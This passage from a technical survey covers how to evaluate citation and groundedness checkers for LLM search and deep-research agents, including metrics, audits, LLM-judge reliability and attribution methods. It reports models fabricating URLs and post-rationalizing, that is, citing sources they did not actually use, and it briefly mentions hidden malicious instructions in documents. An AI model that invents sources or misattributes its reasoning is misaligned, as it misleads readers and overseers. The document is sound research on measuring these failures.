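Small differences between checkers don't establish which is better. The four systems in the comparison by Yin and colleagues were within 2 points of each other, while cleaning the labels changed the gap between o1 and MiniCheck by nearly 5 points. A large gap on a particular kind of claim is more trustworthy, especially if it persists when the labels change. For example, o1, prompted without worked examples, led MiniCheck on CoverBench by 18 points with the original labels and by 22 after cleaning.

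A score also can't show whether a checker that disagrees with the labels is wrong or has caught something the annotators missed. To find out, annotators have to read a sample of the disagreements. They should also read some of the agreements, because mistakes that people and models share will appear only there. They should read both samples before seeing any model's reasoning.

Labels would be easier to correct if annotators marked the unsupported words and gave a reason, as Subbiah and colleagues recommend. They also recommend using several annotation methods and groups of annotators, because each of their methods found errors that the others missed.

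Labels need a way to record that more than one verdict on an item is reasonable. In *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) propose letting raters choose every answer they consider defensible. If raters must choose only one, two people who both find an item debatable may pick opposite answers and appear to disagree. In a test with five commercial models, the usual method selected a judge that performed 34% worse than the one selected when they allowed for ambiguity. The test used toxicity ratings, so the effect may differ in size for groundedness.

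Another option is to add errors deliberately. For *BUMP* (2022), people edited errors into summaries, so the researchers knew what was wrong with each edited version. But these errors differed substantially from the ones models make, and someone still has to check the original summaries. HaluEval treated its originals as faithful, but the reviewers found unsupported sentences in them.

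## Do the citations that systems give support their sentences?

Many systems attach citations to their sentences, so a reader who doubts a sentence knows where to look. The system generates these citations itself, so they may be wrong and are not a gold mapping. Someone still has to judge whether the cited pages support each sentence, but doesn't have to search the whole collection of documents.

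### Counting sentences and citations

Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023), in *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, defined citation recall and citation precision for an audit of search assistants. They treated each sentence of an answer as one statement and assigned it the citations that appear inside it. Recall counts sentences:

citation recall = (sentences that their citations together fully support) / (sentences that need support)

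Every statement about the outside world needs support, even "The Pope is Catholic", because what is obvious to one reader may not be obvious to another. Questions to the user and a system's statements about itself don't need support. Annotators use the AIS (Attributable to Identified Sources) test and check whether "According to the cited webpages, [statement]" is true. A statement about the outside world with no citation is unsupported even if it is true.

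Precision counts citations. Annotators decide whether each one gives full, partial or no support to its sentence, and then:

citation precision = (F + P) / N

N is the number of citations in the answer, and F is the number that fully support their sentence. P is the number that partly support their sentence, counted only when the sentence's citations fully support it together and none does so alone. For example, one sentence says that cycling improves cardiovascular health and lowers cholesterol, and cites a page for each benefit. Neither page supports the whole sentence, but both citations count as correct because the reader needs both.

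Here is how these rules apply to an invented answer of four sentences:

| Sentence | Its citations | Supported? | Correct citations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Two, each supporting a different half | Yes | 2 of 2 |
| 2 | One supporting all of it, one supporting half | Yes | 1 of 2 |
| 3 | One supporting half | No | 0 of 1 |
| 4 | None | No | – |

Recall is 2/4, or 50%, and precision is 3/5, or 60%. Deleting the fourth sentence would raise recall to 67% and leave precision unchanged. Using both measures also makes it harder to score well by inflating just one. Liu and colleagues point out that a system that cited every page on the internet for every sentence would have high recall but very low precision.

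Neither measure shows whether the model used the cited page when it wrote the sentence.

### One answer, several scores

Later evaluations kept the names "precision" and "recall" but changed how they are calculated. TREC's RAG track tests systems that retrieve passages and write cited answers from them. In *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track*, Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues (2025) gave 1 point for full support, 0.5 for partial support and 0 for no support. Weighted precision divides the points by the number of citations, and weighted recall divides them by the number of sentences.

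Suppose an answer has three sentences. One passage partly supports the first, another fully supports the second, and the third has no citation. Then:

weighted precision = (0.5 + 1) / 2 = 0.75

weighted recall = (0.5 + 1) / 3 = 0.5

Because of limited funds, the TREC judges graded only the first citation of each sentence. Weighted precision and weighted recall are therefore equal when every sentence has a citation, and a gap between them means that some sentences have none. One submission had a weighted precision of 0.698 and a weighted recall of 0.445, so roughly a third of its sentences were uncited.

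Two other schemes would score the three-sentence answer differently again. ScholarQA-CS2, a benchmark of computer science questions examined in *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (Hwang, Naik and colleagues, 2026), accepts partial support for precision but requires full support for recall. *DeepResearch Bench* (Du, Xu and colleagues, 2025) gives each pair of statement and web address a yes-or-no verdict and reports the share of supported pairs as citation accuracy, which excludes statements without a citation.

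| Scheme | Precision or accuracy | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Thakur and colleagues | 75% | 50% |
| Liu and colleagues | 50% | 33% |
| ScholarQA-CS2 | 100% | 33% |
| Du and colleagues | 50%, if the judge rejects the partly supported sentence | Not measured |

The same answer can have a precision of 50%, 75% or 100%, so percentages from different papers can't be compared directly. Similarly, both citations in the cycling sentence are correct under the 2023 definition, but a judge that sees one page at a time could reject both unless the software first splits the sentence into two statements.

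Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *DeepTRACE*, replace recall with a measure they call thoroughness. Write Cᵢⱼ = 1 if statement i cites source j, and Sᵢⱼ = 1 if source j supports statement i, with 0 otherwise. Then:

citation accuracy = Σ CᵢⱼSᵢⱼ / Σ Cᵢⱼ

citation thoroughness = Σ CᵢⱼSᵢⱼ / Σ Sᵢⱼ

In the worked example, four of an answer's seven citations are accurate, so accuracy is 4/7, or 57%. There are ten pairs in which a source supports a statement, and the answer cites four of them, so thoroughness is 4/10, or 40%. Low thoroughness doesn't imply low recall, though. If five sources support a sentence and the system cites one, thoroughness for that sentence is 20%, but the reader has all the support they need.

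The rules for uncited sentences vary too. *DEEPRUBRIC* (Zhu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) rewards a research agent for its citations during training, and an uncited sentence lowers recall only if a judge model classifies it as needing a citation. A lenient judge model could exempt many sentences that Liu and colleagues would count as unsupported.

### Does the cited page exist?

All these measures assume that the cited page can be opened. In 2023, a court sanctioned a New York lawyer for filing a brief with case citations that ChatGPT had invented. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, measured how often systems invent web addresses. They tried to open about 23,000 links from ten systems' answers to the DeepResearch Bench tasks. They looked up each dead link in the Wayback Machine, an archive of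 web pages, and classified it as stale if the archive had a copy and as fabricated if it didn't.

Depending on the system, 5% to 18% of links were dead and 3% to 13% were fabricated. Rao and colleagues call their rates lower bounds, since an invented address that happens to open a generic page would go uncounted. But the rates could also be too high, because some real pages were never archived, so a missing archived copy doesn't prove that a link was fabricated.

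In one study, deep research agents, which search, read and write long reports, fabricated 10.7% of their links, while ordinary models with a search tool fabricated 4.8%. But the study included only two deep research agents, and 73% of their links came from Google's agent. Google's agent fabricated 13.3% of its links and OpenAI's fabricated 3.5%, which is below the average for the search models. The result is therefore better evidence about Google's 2025 agent than about agents in general.

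Auditors need to check that a cited page exists before they check whether it supports the sentence. Otherwise, a fabricated link is either left out of the score or counted as an ordinary mismatch. DeepTRACE, for example, leaves out the roughly 15% of addresses that its software could not open. This is defensible because some of those pages were behind paywalls, but it can hide fabrication. Suppose a report has 100 citations, 15 of which don't open, and 68 of the other 85 support their sentences. Citation accuracy is 80% if the auditor leaves out the 15 and 68% if the auditor counts them as unsupported.

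If the auditor marks dead links "not supported", the score doesn't show what needs fixing. A stale link requires a fresher search index or an archived copy, while a fabricated one requires a system that cites only addresses it has retrieved. If the page exists but doesn't support the sentence, someone has to correct the sentence or find a better source.

Dead links are fairly easy to fix. Rao and colleagues gave three models a link checker to use while answering 435 questions. The share of dead links fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The checker couldn't classify another 10% to 20% of links, often because a website blocked automated visits. When the researchers opened a sample of these in a real browser, 89% were live or merely blocked.

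A working link is weak evidence that a source supports a sentence, because a real page may have nothing to do with it. *BizSage* (2026) presents a business research system and audits its rivals. One rival, InternAgent-1.5, had only five invented references, but about 40% of its real ones came from unrelated fields. BizSage's own system got a perfect score, which deserves some caution because its developers ran the comparison.

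### What audits have found

In early 2023, Liu and colleagues audited four search assistants: Bing Chat, NeevaAI, Perplexity and YouChat. They used 1,450 queries, including real Google searches, new questions from Reddit and essay questions from an Oxford entrance exam. The 34 annotators who judged the answers found that citations fully supported only 51.5% of sentences, and that 74.5% of citations supported their sentence.

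Answers that people found more useful tended to have less precise citations (correlation −0.96). Liu and colleagues suggest that some systems copied closely from the cited pages, which made their citations accurate but filled the answers with irrelevant text. Worledge and colleagues later found a similar trade-off between usefulness and ease of checking.

In the same year, Gao, Yen and colleagues published ALCE, a benchmark for answers with citations. According to Thakur and colleagues, it used an NLI model as the judge instead of human annotators. This makes it cheap to test many systems, but the scores are less trustworthy when the cited pages are long.

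Audits of deep research agents now mostly rely on LLM judges. Du and colleagues had specialists write 100 research tasks in 22 fields, half in English and half in Chinese. Gemini 2.5 Flash extracts the cited statements from each report, merges duplicates that cite the same page for the same fact, and decides whether each page supports its statement. Each task counts equally in the average accuracy, and a report with no citations scores zero. They also report the average number of supported citations per task, because a system can get high accuracy by citing very little.

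Narayanan Venkit and colleagues used 303 questions, more than half of them slanted debate questions such as "Why can alternative energy effectively not replace fossil fuels?", with GPT-5 as the judge. Three companies' agents appear in both audits:

| Deep research agent | Accuracy (%), DeepResearch Bench, April–May 2025 | Supported citations per task | Accuracy (%), DeepTRACE, August 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
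| Perplexity | 90.2 | 31 | 58.0 |
| Google Gemini | 81.4 | 111 | 50.3 |
| OpenAI | 78.0 | 41 | 79.1 |

Perplexity's agent had the best accuracy of the three in one audit and was 21 points behind OpenAI's in the other. The audits had different questions, judges and dates, so nobody can tell from these figures whether Perplexity's citations got worse over the summer.

The DeepTRACE figures also show signs of errors. Gemini's accuracy is 40.3% in the paper's text but 50.3% in its table. OpenAI's agent has exactly 87.5% on three unrelated measures. According to the table, 97.5% of the relevant statements in Perplexity's reports had no support from any listed source, which is hard to reconcile with 58% of its citations being accurate.

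Expert time is a particularly expensive obstacle in medicine. *How well do LLMs cite relevant medical references?* (2024) presents SourceCheckup, an automated system that writes medical questions and scores whether models back their answers with relevant sources. Its scores matched the consensus of three US-licensed physicians 88% of the time. Dead links are also a problem. Rao and colleagues found that 17.4% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's links on healthcare and medicine were dead, compared with 4.0% for mathematics.

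Few users would watch a whole video to confirm one detail in an answer that cites it. Samieyan Sahneh and Aiello (2025), in *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search*, collected 11,943 claims for which Gemini 2.5 Pro had cited a YouTube video. Three LLM judges compared each claim with the video's transcript, title, description and upload date. The judges found between 3.7% and 18.7% of claims unsupported, depending on how strict the judge was. Typically, the claim gave an exact figure or name that the video never mentioned, or was stronger than the one in the video. Contradictions were less common. The judges did not see the footage, so they would also have marked a claim as unsupported if its evidence appeared only on screen.

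These audits cover systems from 2025 or earlier, so they are weak evidence about the best agents of late 2026. Oumi's February 2026 check of Google's AI Overviews is only a little newer. Researchers still use the older measures, though. For example, *Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents* (October 2026) adopts both citation measures that Du and colleagues defined.

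In *CompareDR*, Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compare 360 reports from nine systems, including ChatGPT's research agent running on GPT-6. They look up sources only for claims that could change the verdict on a report. The results feed into a wider quality score, so they don't show what share of the citations are good.

When several agents produce a report together, auditors may also want to know which agent introduced a bad citation. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026) addresses this question.

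### Can a model replace the human judge?

DeepTRACE alone required about 80,000 judgments of support, far more than its researchers could afford to have people make. They and others instead tested their LLM judges on small samples that people had also labelled:

| Source | Judge | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|
| Du and colleagues | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96% where people found support, 92% where they found none (100 pairs in all) |
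| Samieyan Sahneh and Aiello | Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5.2 and Grok 4.1 Fast | 80% to 95%, depending on judge and annotator (about 100 claims per annotator) |
| Narayanan Venkit and colleagues | GPT-5 | Correlation of 0.62 (100 judgments) |
| Hwang and colleagues | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 69% on claims, 75% on citations (80 claims) |
| Thakur and colleagues | GPT-4o | 56% on a three-level scale (6,742 sentences) |

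Gemini 2.5 Flash appears both near the top and near the bottom of this table, so its agreement with people evidently depends a lot on the material, the instructions and which people it is compared with.

TREC ran by far the largest of these tests, with trained judges from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). On 22 topics, the judges graded how well the first cited passage supported each sentence without seeing GPT-4o's grade, and their grades matched GPT-4o's 56% of the time. On 14 other topics, they saw GPT-4o's grade and could change it, and agreement rose to 72%. This increase doesn't show that GPT-4o's grades were good, because judges may simply accept a grade they are shown, and the two sets of topics were different.

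The 56% is low partly because the scale has three levels. Thakur and colleagues publish enough counts to recalculate agreement on a simpler question, whether the passage fully supports the sentence. On that question, GPT-4o and the NIST judges agreed about 74% of the time, for a kappa of about 0.47. A kappa in the 0.7s may be typical of two human annotators.

GPT-4o was better at ranking whole systems. Its ranking of the 45 submissions correlated with the human ranking at above 0.79 (Kendall's tau, where 1 means the same order). As with AutoAIS, a strong correlation doesn't mean the individual verdicts are reliable.

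To check who was right when GPT-4o and the NIST judges disagreed, Thakur and colleagues then had another person grade a sample of 537 disagreements from scratch. For the topics that the NIST judges had graded without help, this independent judge agreed with GPT-4o 51% of the time and with the NIST judge 31%. For the topics with edited grades, the figures were 52% and 37%. The NIST judges had sometimes missed evidence in the middle or at the end of a passage, while GPT-4o sometimes skipped the end of a sentence or gave partial credit to a passage that was only on the same theme.

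If the independent judge was always right, and GPT-4o and the NIST judges were right whenever they agreed, then GPT-4o gave the correct grade about 78% of the time and the NIST judges about 70%. Both assumptions are generous, because only one person did the regrading and nobody rechecked the grades on which GPT-4o and the NIST judges agreed, where they may have made the same mistakes.

Hwang and colleagues found that the LLM judge was clearly more lenient than people. They gave 15 researchers in AI and language processing a total of 80 claims from generated reports, with excerpts from the cited papers, and asked them to mark a claim as fully supported only if the sources supported every aspect of it. The researchers agreed with the LLM on 69% of claims. In 85% of the disagreements (about 21 of 25), the LLM accepted a claim that the researcher had rejected. The researchers often found claims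 from one system, Elicit, confusing. Without Elicit, agreement rose to 75% on claims and 81% on citations.

These results conflict less than they seem to. In both studies, the LLM was more lenient than the people it was first compared with. In the recalculated TREC figures, GPT-4o was more lenient in about 60% of disagreements over full support. But only Thakur and colleagues asked another person to settle the disagreements over support, so the 85% from Hwang and colleagues shows which way the LLM and the people differed without establishing who was wrong.

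The human judges also worked under different conditions. The NIST judges made thousands of judgments on everyday topics such as Taylor Swift's relationships, and some of their errors came from careless reading. The 15 researchers judged only 80 claims in total, in a field they knew and with strict instructions. Expertise may make people harder to satisfy. In another experiment, Hwang and colleagues had specialists rate reports for citation recall, then checked whether the specialists and the LLM scored the same report in each pair higher. They agreed on 63% of pairs when the questions were near the specialists' fields, but on only 53% when the specialists wrote the questions about their own research.

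The tasks and models also differed. GPT-4o read one sentence and one short passage at a time, which Thakur and colleagues thought worked better than giving it several passages at once. The judge in ScholarQA-CS2 reads a whole section of a report, lists the claims and decides which citations support each one, so it has more chances to overlook a missing detail.

The disagreement affects how to read the audits. If the strict researchers are right, LLM judges accept too many citations and the published accuracy figures are too high. If the independent TREC judge is right, many of the LLM verdicts that people mark as errors are correct.

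## Does a supporting citation show that the model used that source?

A citation audit checks whether the cited page supports the sentence, but a page can support a sentence that the model wrote without using that page. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) give an example in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, where a model names Berlin as the capital of Germany and cites a document containing that fact. The model may have taken the answer from the document, or it may have post-rationalized, their term for remembering the answer from training and then looking for a matching passage. The output is the same either way, so comparing it with the document can't show which happened.

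Under one definition, a citation is faithful only if the model retrieved the document, the document supports the statement, and the document had a causal effect on the statement, meaning the model actually used it. Some systems can't meet the last condition because they write the whole answer before searching for citations.

### When does genuine use matter?

A supporting citation is enough for a reader who only wants to know whether a sentence is grounded, however the model produced the sentence. For this purpose, Radevski and colleagues, whose highlighted evidence helped people check answers, trained a 1-billion-parameter model to find supporting sentences after another model has written the answer. On HotpotQA, where questions need evidence from several articles, the smaller model reached an F1 of 78%, compared with 53% for a prompted model 70 times its size.

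Whether the model used the cited source matters when an overseer treats the citation as an explanation of the answer. Wallat and colleagues mention legal and medical questions, where the documents are complex and support is hard to judge. Suppose a model recommends a drug dose and cites a guideline, and doctors later change the dose in that guideline. If the model took the dose from the guideline, giving it the new version should change its answer. It may keep recommending the old dose if that dose came from its training data.

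Knowing what the model used also helps explain its mistakes. If a model misreads a passage, a search for sources that support its sentence may find nothing. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024) point out in *ContextCite* that a method for tracing causes should find the misread passage.

### Planting words in the wrong passage

Wallat and colleagues tested Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model that its developer, Cohere, trained to answer with citations. They reasoned that if the answer stays the same, adding irrelevant text to the sources shouldn't change what the model cites. The test has four steps:

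1. The model reads five Wikipedia passages and answers a question with citations.
2. The researchers copy a short cited phrase from the answer, such as "Emperor penguin", and append it to a passage that the model did not cite for that phrase.
3. The model answers again with the altered passage among its sources.
4. The researchers check whether the phrase reappears and whether the model now cites the altered passage.

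The model cited the altered passage in 12% of cases when the passage was random, 57% when the model had judged it relevant but not cited it, and 55% when the model had cited it for something else.

Wallat and colleagues' summary that up to 57% of citations lack faithfulness is too strong, because the percentages cover only the answers in which the phrase reappeared, which were 63% to 70% of trials. If the model never cited the altered passage in the other trials, the 57% would fall to between 36% and 40%. The test also measures how often the model cites a misleading passage, and ordinary sources may contain few such passages.

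### What happens without the planted words?

Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a much smaller model. When they asked who plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight*, the model named Heath Ledger and cited the Wikipedia article about him. They then appended four words from its answer, "Heath Ledger plays the", to a plot summary of a Batman cartoon. The model gave the same answer but cited the cartoon, although the Ledger article was still among its sources.

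A model might cite an altered passage even without the planted words, so Khan and Bhuyan added a control and subtracted its rate:

attributable rate = P(cites the passage | words planted) − P(cites the passage | no words planted)

The effect of this control depends on the passage:

- **Retrieved but uncited passages.** Taking the planted words out restores the original sources exactly. The model always chose its most likely next token, so it would repeat its original answer. The control rate is therefore 0, and the raw rate survives unchanged.
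- **Passages from an unrelated question.** Without planted words, the models cited these in only 17 of 7,625 cases, so nearly all of the raw rate survives.
- **Passages already cited for another sentence.** Counting any citation of the passage gives a raw rate of 79% to 90%. But the control rate is 100%, because the researchers selected passages that the model was already citing. The high raw rate is an artefact of that selection.

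When Khan and Bhuyan counted only citations attached to the relevant sentence, the attributable rate for already-cited passages was 11% to 20%. Wallat and colleagues had also tried to match citations to the original statement, so this control doesn't show that their 55% figure is an artefact.

The table gives the attributable rates for the main version of the test, which uses retrieved but uncited passages. The last three columns are for search agents trained from the same base model.

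| Question collection | Base model (95% interval) | Search-R1 | ReSearch | R-Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 14.0% (10.4–17.8) | 12.8% | 14.1% | 14.7% |
| QAMPARI | 9.1% (6.2–12.0) | 13.4% | 7.5% | 12.2% |
| HAGRID | 14.8% (11.8–18.2) | 13.8% | 13.6% | 18.6% |
| RAGTruth | 2.9% (1.8–3.9) | 4.1% | 3.6% | 5.9% |

The base model's rates are far below 57%. The control changes nothing in this version, so it isn't the reason. Khan and Bhuyan used a different model, chose the planted words by a different rule, and counted every trial, whether or not the words reappeared. RAGTruth uses web pages instead of Wikipedia and has longer answers, and either difference could explain its low rate.

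The meaning of a moved citation is also debatable. The altered passage contains the planted words, so a model told to answer only from the passages might reasonably cite it. Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge this but did not check by hand how often it applies. The test can also miss post-rationalization, because a model that answers from memory and then carefully picks the best supporting passage would ignore the cartoon and pass. The rates are therefore neither an upper nor a lower limit on how many citations point to sources the model didn't use.

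*How Do LLMs Cite?* (van Dort and Heuss, 2026) used activation patching to study what determines whether Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct cites a source when it answers simple factual questions. This method copies internal values from one run of a model into another to see which ones change the output. Whether the model cited a source depended heavily on shallow cues such as matching names, which fits the Heath Ledger case.

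### Does training for correct answers help?

Developers train many search agents with reinforcement learning that rewards correct final answers. The three agents in the table were trained this way, and R-Search also received rewards for steps in its search. None of the rewards depended on whether a citation named the passage the agent had used.

Khan and Bhuyan found no improvement over the base model. Of the 12 comparisons, only R-Search on RAGTruth was statistically significant, with a rate 3 points worse. The study had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 7 points, so it could easily have missed a small improvement.

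These models have 7 billion parameters, and the result may not hold for larger ones. Khan and Bhuyan also turned off the agents' search and gave every model the same five passages. This makes the comparison fair, but it removes much of what the agents had learned to do. Search-R1 declined to answer 52% of the QAMPARI questions, compared with 37% for the base model, perhaps because it would normally have searched again.

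Khan and Bhuyan suggest adding the planting test to training and penalising an agent when its citation follows the planted words. They did not try this, and an agent could learn to resist planted words without using its sources more.

### Removing parts of the source

A more direct way to test whether the model used a source is to remove part of the source and measure whether the model becomes less likely to produce the same output. ContextCite, from Cohen-Wang and colleagues, removes many random combinations of sentences to do this.

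Write vⱼ = 1 if sentence j stays in the source and 0 if it is missing, and f(v) for the probability that the model produces the original statement from what remains. A probability has to stay between 0 and 1, which makes it awkward to fit with a straight line, so ContextCite converts it to log-odds:

g(v) = log [f(v) / (1 − f(v))]

It then approximates g(v) with a linear formula:

ĝ(v) = b + w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + w_d v_d

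Each weight w estimates how much one of the d sentences contributed. Over n random combinations, ContextCite chooses b and the weights to minimise

(1/n) Σᵢ (g(vᵢ) − ĝ(vᵢ))² + λ Σⱼ |wⱼ|

The squared term is the prediction error. The λ term makes the model sparse by pushing the weights of unimportant sentences to zero.

For example, suppose a model reads a council's minutes and writes, "The council closed the bridge for a cycle race." One sentence of the minutes records the closure for the race, another thanks the race's organisers, and a third reports cracks in the bridge. With invented probabilities, the results might be:

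| Sentences removed | Probability of the output | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.90 | 2.2 |
| Thanks to the organisers | 0.75 | 1.1 |
| Closure for the race | 0.25 | −1.1 |
| Both of these | 0.10 | −2.2 |

If removing the sentence about cracks never makes a difference, and we ignore the small effect of λ, the fitted formula is

ĝ(v) = −2.2 + 3.3 × closure + 1.1 × thanks + 0 × cracks

The closure sentence therefore contributed most. To test such a ranking, the researchers remove the top-ranked sentences and measure how far the log-probability of the output falls. Removing the closure sentence lowers it by log(0.90/0.25) = 1.28. If a method wrongly ranked the thank-you sentence first, removing that sentence would lower it by only log(0.90/0.75) = 0.18.

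Cohen-Wang and colleagues ran this test on two small models with news articles, Wikipedia articles and HotpotQA. ContextCite matched or beat simpler methods, such as averaging the model's attention to each sentence or measuring similarity of meaning. It usually needed only 32 combinations, even for sources of about 100 sentences, because few sentences affect any one statement. But those 32 extra runs take 32 times as much computation as writing the answer.

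ContextCite can also find text that improperly influences the output. When researchers hid malicious instructions in documents, ContextCite ranked the hidden text as the most influential source in 85% to 99% of cases, depending on the model and type of attack.

### Why repeated information defeats removal tests

Suppose ten news articles contain the same fact and the model reads all of them. Removing any one article has no effect, because the other nine still contain the fact. Someone who tested the sources by removing one at a time would conclude that none of them mattered.

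Random combinations help only if some of them leave out every copy. ContextCite removes each source with a probability of one half, so all ten copies are missing from only one combination in 1,024. The chance that at least one of 32 combinations leaves out all ten is about 3%. In the other 97% of cases, the model always has a copy, and all ten weights come out near zero.

A linear formula fails even with two copies, because it can't represent "either one is enough". Suppose the output has a probability of 0.90 when at least one copy is present and 0.10 when both are missing. The best linear fit to the log-odds predicts 0.96 with both copies and 0.75 with one, although losing one copy leaves the actual probability at 0.90.

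The weights are also near zero when a model learned the fact in training. Removing all the copies together can distinguish this case from one where several sources repeat the fact. If the statement's probability then drops sharply, the model depended on the sources. If it stays high, the model could have written the statement without them, but it may still have used one.

Removal can fail for other reasons too. Cohen-Wang and colleagues give this example of an output: "He was born in 1990. He is 34 years old." The test for the second sentence keeps the first in the output, so the model can still work out the age after the birth year is removed from the source. The same problem could affect long reports, whose later sections often build on earlier ones. Removing a source sentence can also change what a pronoun in the next sentence refers to.

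### Learning from removals and reading the model's internals

Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, reduce the cost with a method called AT2. A language model has many attention heads, components that determine how much it draws on each earlier token when it produces the next one. Some heads are much better guides to source use than others, so AT2 learns a coefficient θ for each head:

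score of a source = Σ θₕ × (attention from head h to that source)

AT2 learns the coefficients from 32 removals on each of 2,000 examples, or about 64,000 runs of the model. After that, scoring the sources of a new answer takes less than half the time of a single run. ContextCite needs at least 32 runs per answer, so AT2 takes less computation overall after about 2,000 answers. It did about as well as the removal methods on models of up to 8 billion parameters. But it is trained on the effects of removals, so it probably has the same problem with repeated information.

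Chuang, Cohen-Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SelfCite*, use removal to improve the citations that a model writes. If C is the whole source, E the cited sentences and r the statement, the reward is

log p(r | E) − log p(r | C without E)

The reward is high when the cited sentences alone are enough to produce the statement and the rest of the source is not. In the bridge example, citing only the closure sentence gives a reward of log(0.75/0.25) = 1.1, and adding the thanks raises it to log(0.90/0.10) = 2.2. Adding the irrelevant sentence about cracks leaves it at 2.2, so the reward doesn't discourage padding. The researchers therefore limited the length of citations and balanced the lengths in the training data. Without the balancing, citation precision on HotpotQA fell from 82.3% to 62.9%.

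SelfCite raised an 8-billion-parameter model's citation F1 from 73.8 to 79.1 on a benchmark of long documents by training the model and choosing the best of up to ten candidate citations for each statement. Training alone reached 77.9. ContextCite scored 64.3 with 32 runs and 68.9 with 256, and Anthropic's commercial citation service scored 81.3. GPT-4o graded the citations by whether they supported the statements, so the scores don't measure whether the trained model used the sentences it cited.

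*Model Internals-based Answer Attribution for Trustworthy Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Qi, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) introduces MIRAGE, a method that traces source use through the model's internal calculations. MIRAGE compares the model's predictions for each answer token with and without the sources, and selects the tokens whose predictions change most. It then uses gradients, which measure how sensitive a prediction is to small changes in the input, to find the source tokens behind each change. This takes two ordinary runs plus a backward pass, which computes the gradients, for each selected token. MIRAGE also requires access to the model's weights, so outsiders can't use it on closed commercial models.

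On short answers in five languages, MIRAGE agreed with human annotators 83.4% of the time, or 86.7% after tuning on 142 labelled examples. An 11-billion-parameter entailment model reached 84.2% using machine translation. On longer answers from one 7-billion-parameter model, MIRAGE's citations had an F1 of 45.6%, compared with 30.6% for the model's own citations. For another model, the scores were much closer, at 27.6% and 26.0%.

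The annotators and the entailment model that graded the longer answers both checked whether the passages supported the text. A perfect detector of genuine use would give different results whenever the model ignored a supporting passage or relied on one it had misread. In one of the paper's examples, a model wrote that entering a code on the keypad can prevent false alarms. The passage it cited explained only how to stop the siren after setting it off by accident. MIRAGE attached no citation, which Qi and colleagues count as a success because the passage doesn't support the sentence. But the model may well have misread that passage, and if it did, a detector of genuine use should have cited it.

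## What goes wrong when the source is a book or hundreds of pages?

Most of the checkers described so far were tested on sources of a few pages. A novel runs to about 120,000 tokens, and the documents in a court case can be longer. A checker can handle a source this long in three ways. It can read the whole source for every claim, which keeps all the evidence available but takes a lot of compute and works only if the source fits within the model's input limit. It can split the source into chunks and check the claim against each one, which separates evidence that belongs together. Or it can search for the most relevant passages and read only those, which takes little compute but fails when the search misses the evidence.

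### Searching before checking

Bishop, Xie and Ananiadou (2023), in *LongDocFACTScore*, built a method that searches first. It has six steps:

1. Split the source and the output into sentences.
2. Turn each sentence into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for sentences with similar meanings.
3. For each output sentence, find the three source sentences with the most similar embeddings.
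4. Join each of these to the sentences before and after it, which makes a snippet.
5. Score the output sentence against each snippet with an existing metric, and keep the highest score.
6. Average these scores over all the output sentences.

The last two steps work as in the simpler version of SummaC, but with three snippets instead of every source sentence. The metric was BARTScore, which estimates how likely a language model would be to write the sentence after reading the snippet. Scoring 15 articles took 8 seconds with the snippets and 134 seconds with every source sentence.

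When BARTScore was applied to source snippets chosen by embedding similarity, its rank correlation with human labels was 0.61 on two sets of scientific papers. BARTScore on its own, which cuts off the end of a long article, reached 0.39 and 0.49. But the annotators had seen only two snippets for each sentence, which the researchers had also chosen by embedding similarity. If the evidence was elsewhere in the paper, the annotators would have labelled the sentence unsupported and the metric would have scored it low, so a shared error would have counted as agreement. On another collection, whose annotators considered the whole article, the correlation was only 0.29, barely above the 0.26 for a simple count of shared word pairs.

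A search can miss the evidence a checker needs. Suppose 300 pages of council minutes cover the closure of a bridge, and a model's summary includes the sentence "The bridge reopened in June after repairs." The only evidence is a line in the June minutes: "Members welcomed the return of traffic to the crossing now that the contractor has finished." Dozens of other sentences mention the bridge, repairs or reopening by name, so the search returns three of those instead. None of them supports the claim, so the checker marks it as unsupported, and the reader can't tell this false alarm from a hallucination.

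If the search misses the evidence for 10% of supported claims, even a perfect checker will reject those claims. Under the conjunctive rule, only about 4% of fully grounded 30-claim reports would then pass. A search can also lead the checker to accept a claim that the full source contradicts. If the council approved a plan in April and cancelled it in May, a checker that sees only the April passage would accept the claim that the plan is going ahead.

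Mujahid, Wright and Augenstein (2025), in *Stress Testing Factual Consistency Metrics for Long-Document Summarization*, published scores that suggest how much a search can lose. They ran the 7-billion-parameter version of MiniCheck on the same summaries twice, once with retrieved snippets and once, it appears, with the whole source:

| Source | Average score with snippets | Average score with the whole source |
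|---|---|---|
| Science fiction stories | 0.15 | 0.56 |
| Legal judgments | 0.53 | 0.84 |
| Computer science papers | 0.15 | 0.32 |

The paper describes all the summaries as human-written, so much of the difference is probably false alarms. The exact share is unknown because nobody labelled the summaries.

### Seven edits that should change nothing

Mujahid and colleagues mainly tested whether metrics give the same score to summaries that mean the same thing. They used 711 summaries of sources whose average length ranged from about 6,000 tokens for stories to 15,000 for papers. GPT-4o edited each summary in seven ways: paraphrasing it, simplifying it, shortening it, replacing words with synonyms, using a narrower vocabulary, adding equivalent negations, and inserting an unrelated sentence from the source. The six metrics were BARTScore, both versions of SummaC, AlignScore, MiniCheck and UniEval,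 which has a model answer questions about a text's quality.

MiniCheck's scores were among the steadiest. Its average moved by at most 0.03 for the five edits that only reworded or shortened the summary. AlignScore's scores were less stable, especially on legal texts, where paraphrasing lowered its average from 0.52 to 0.38.

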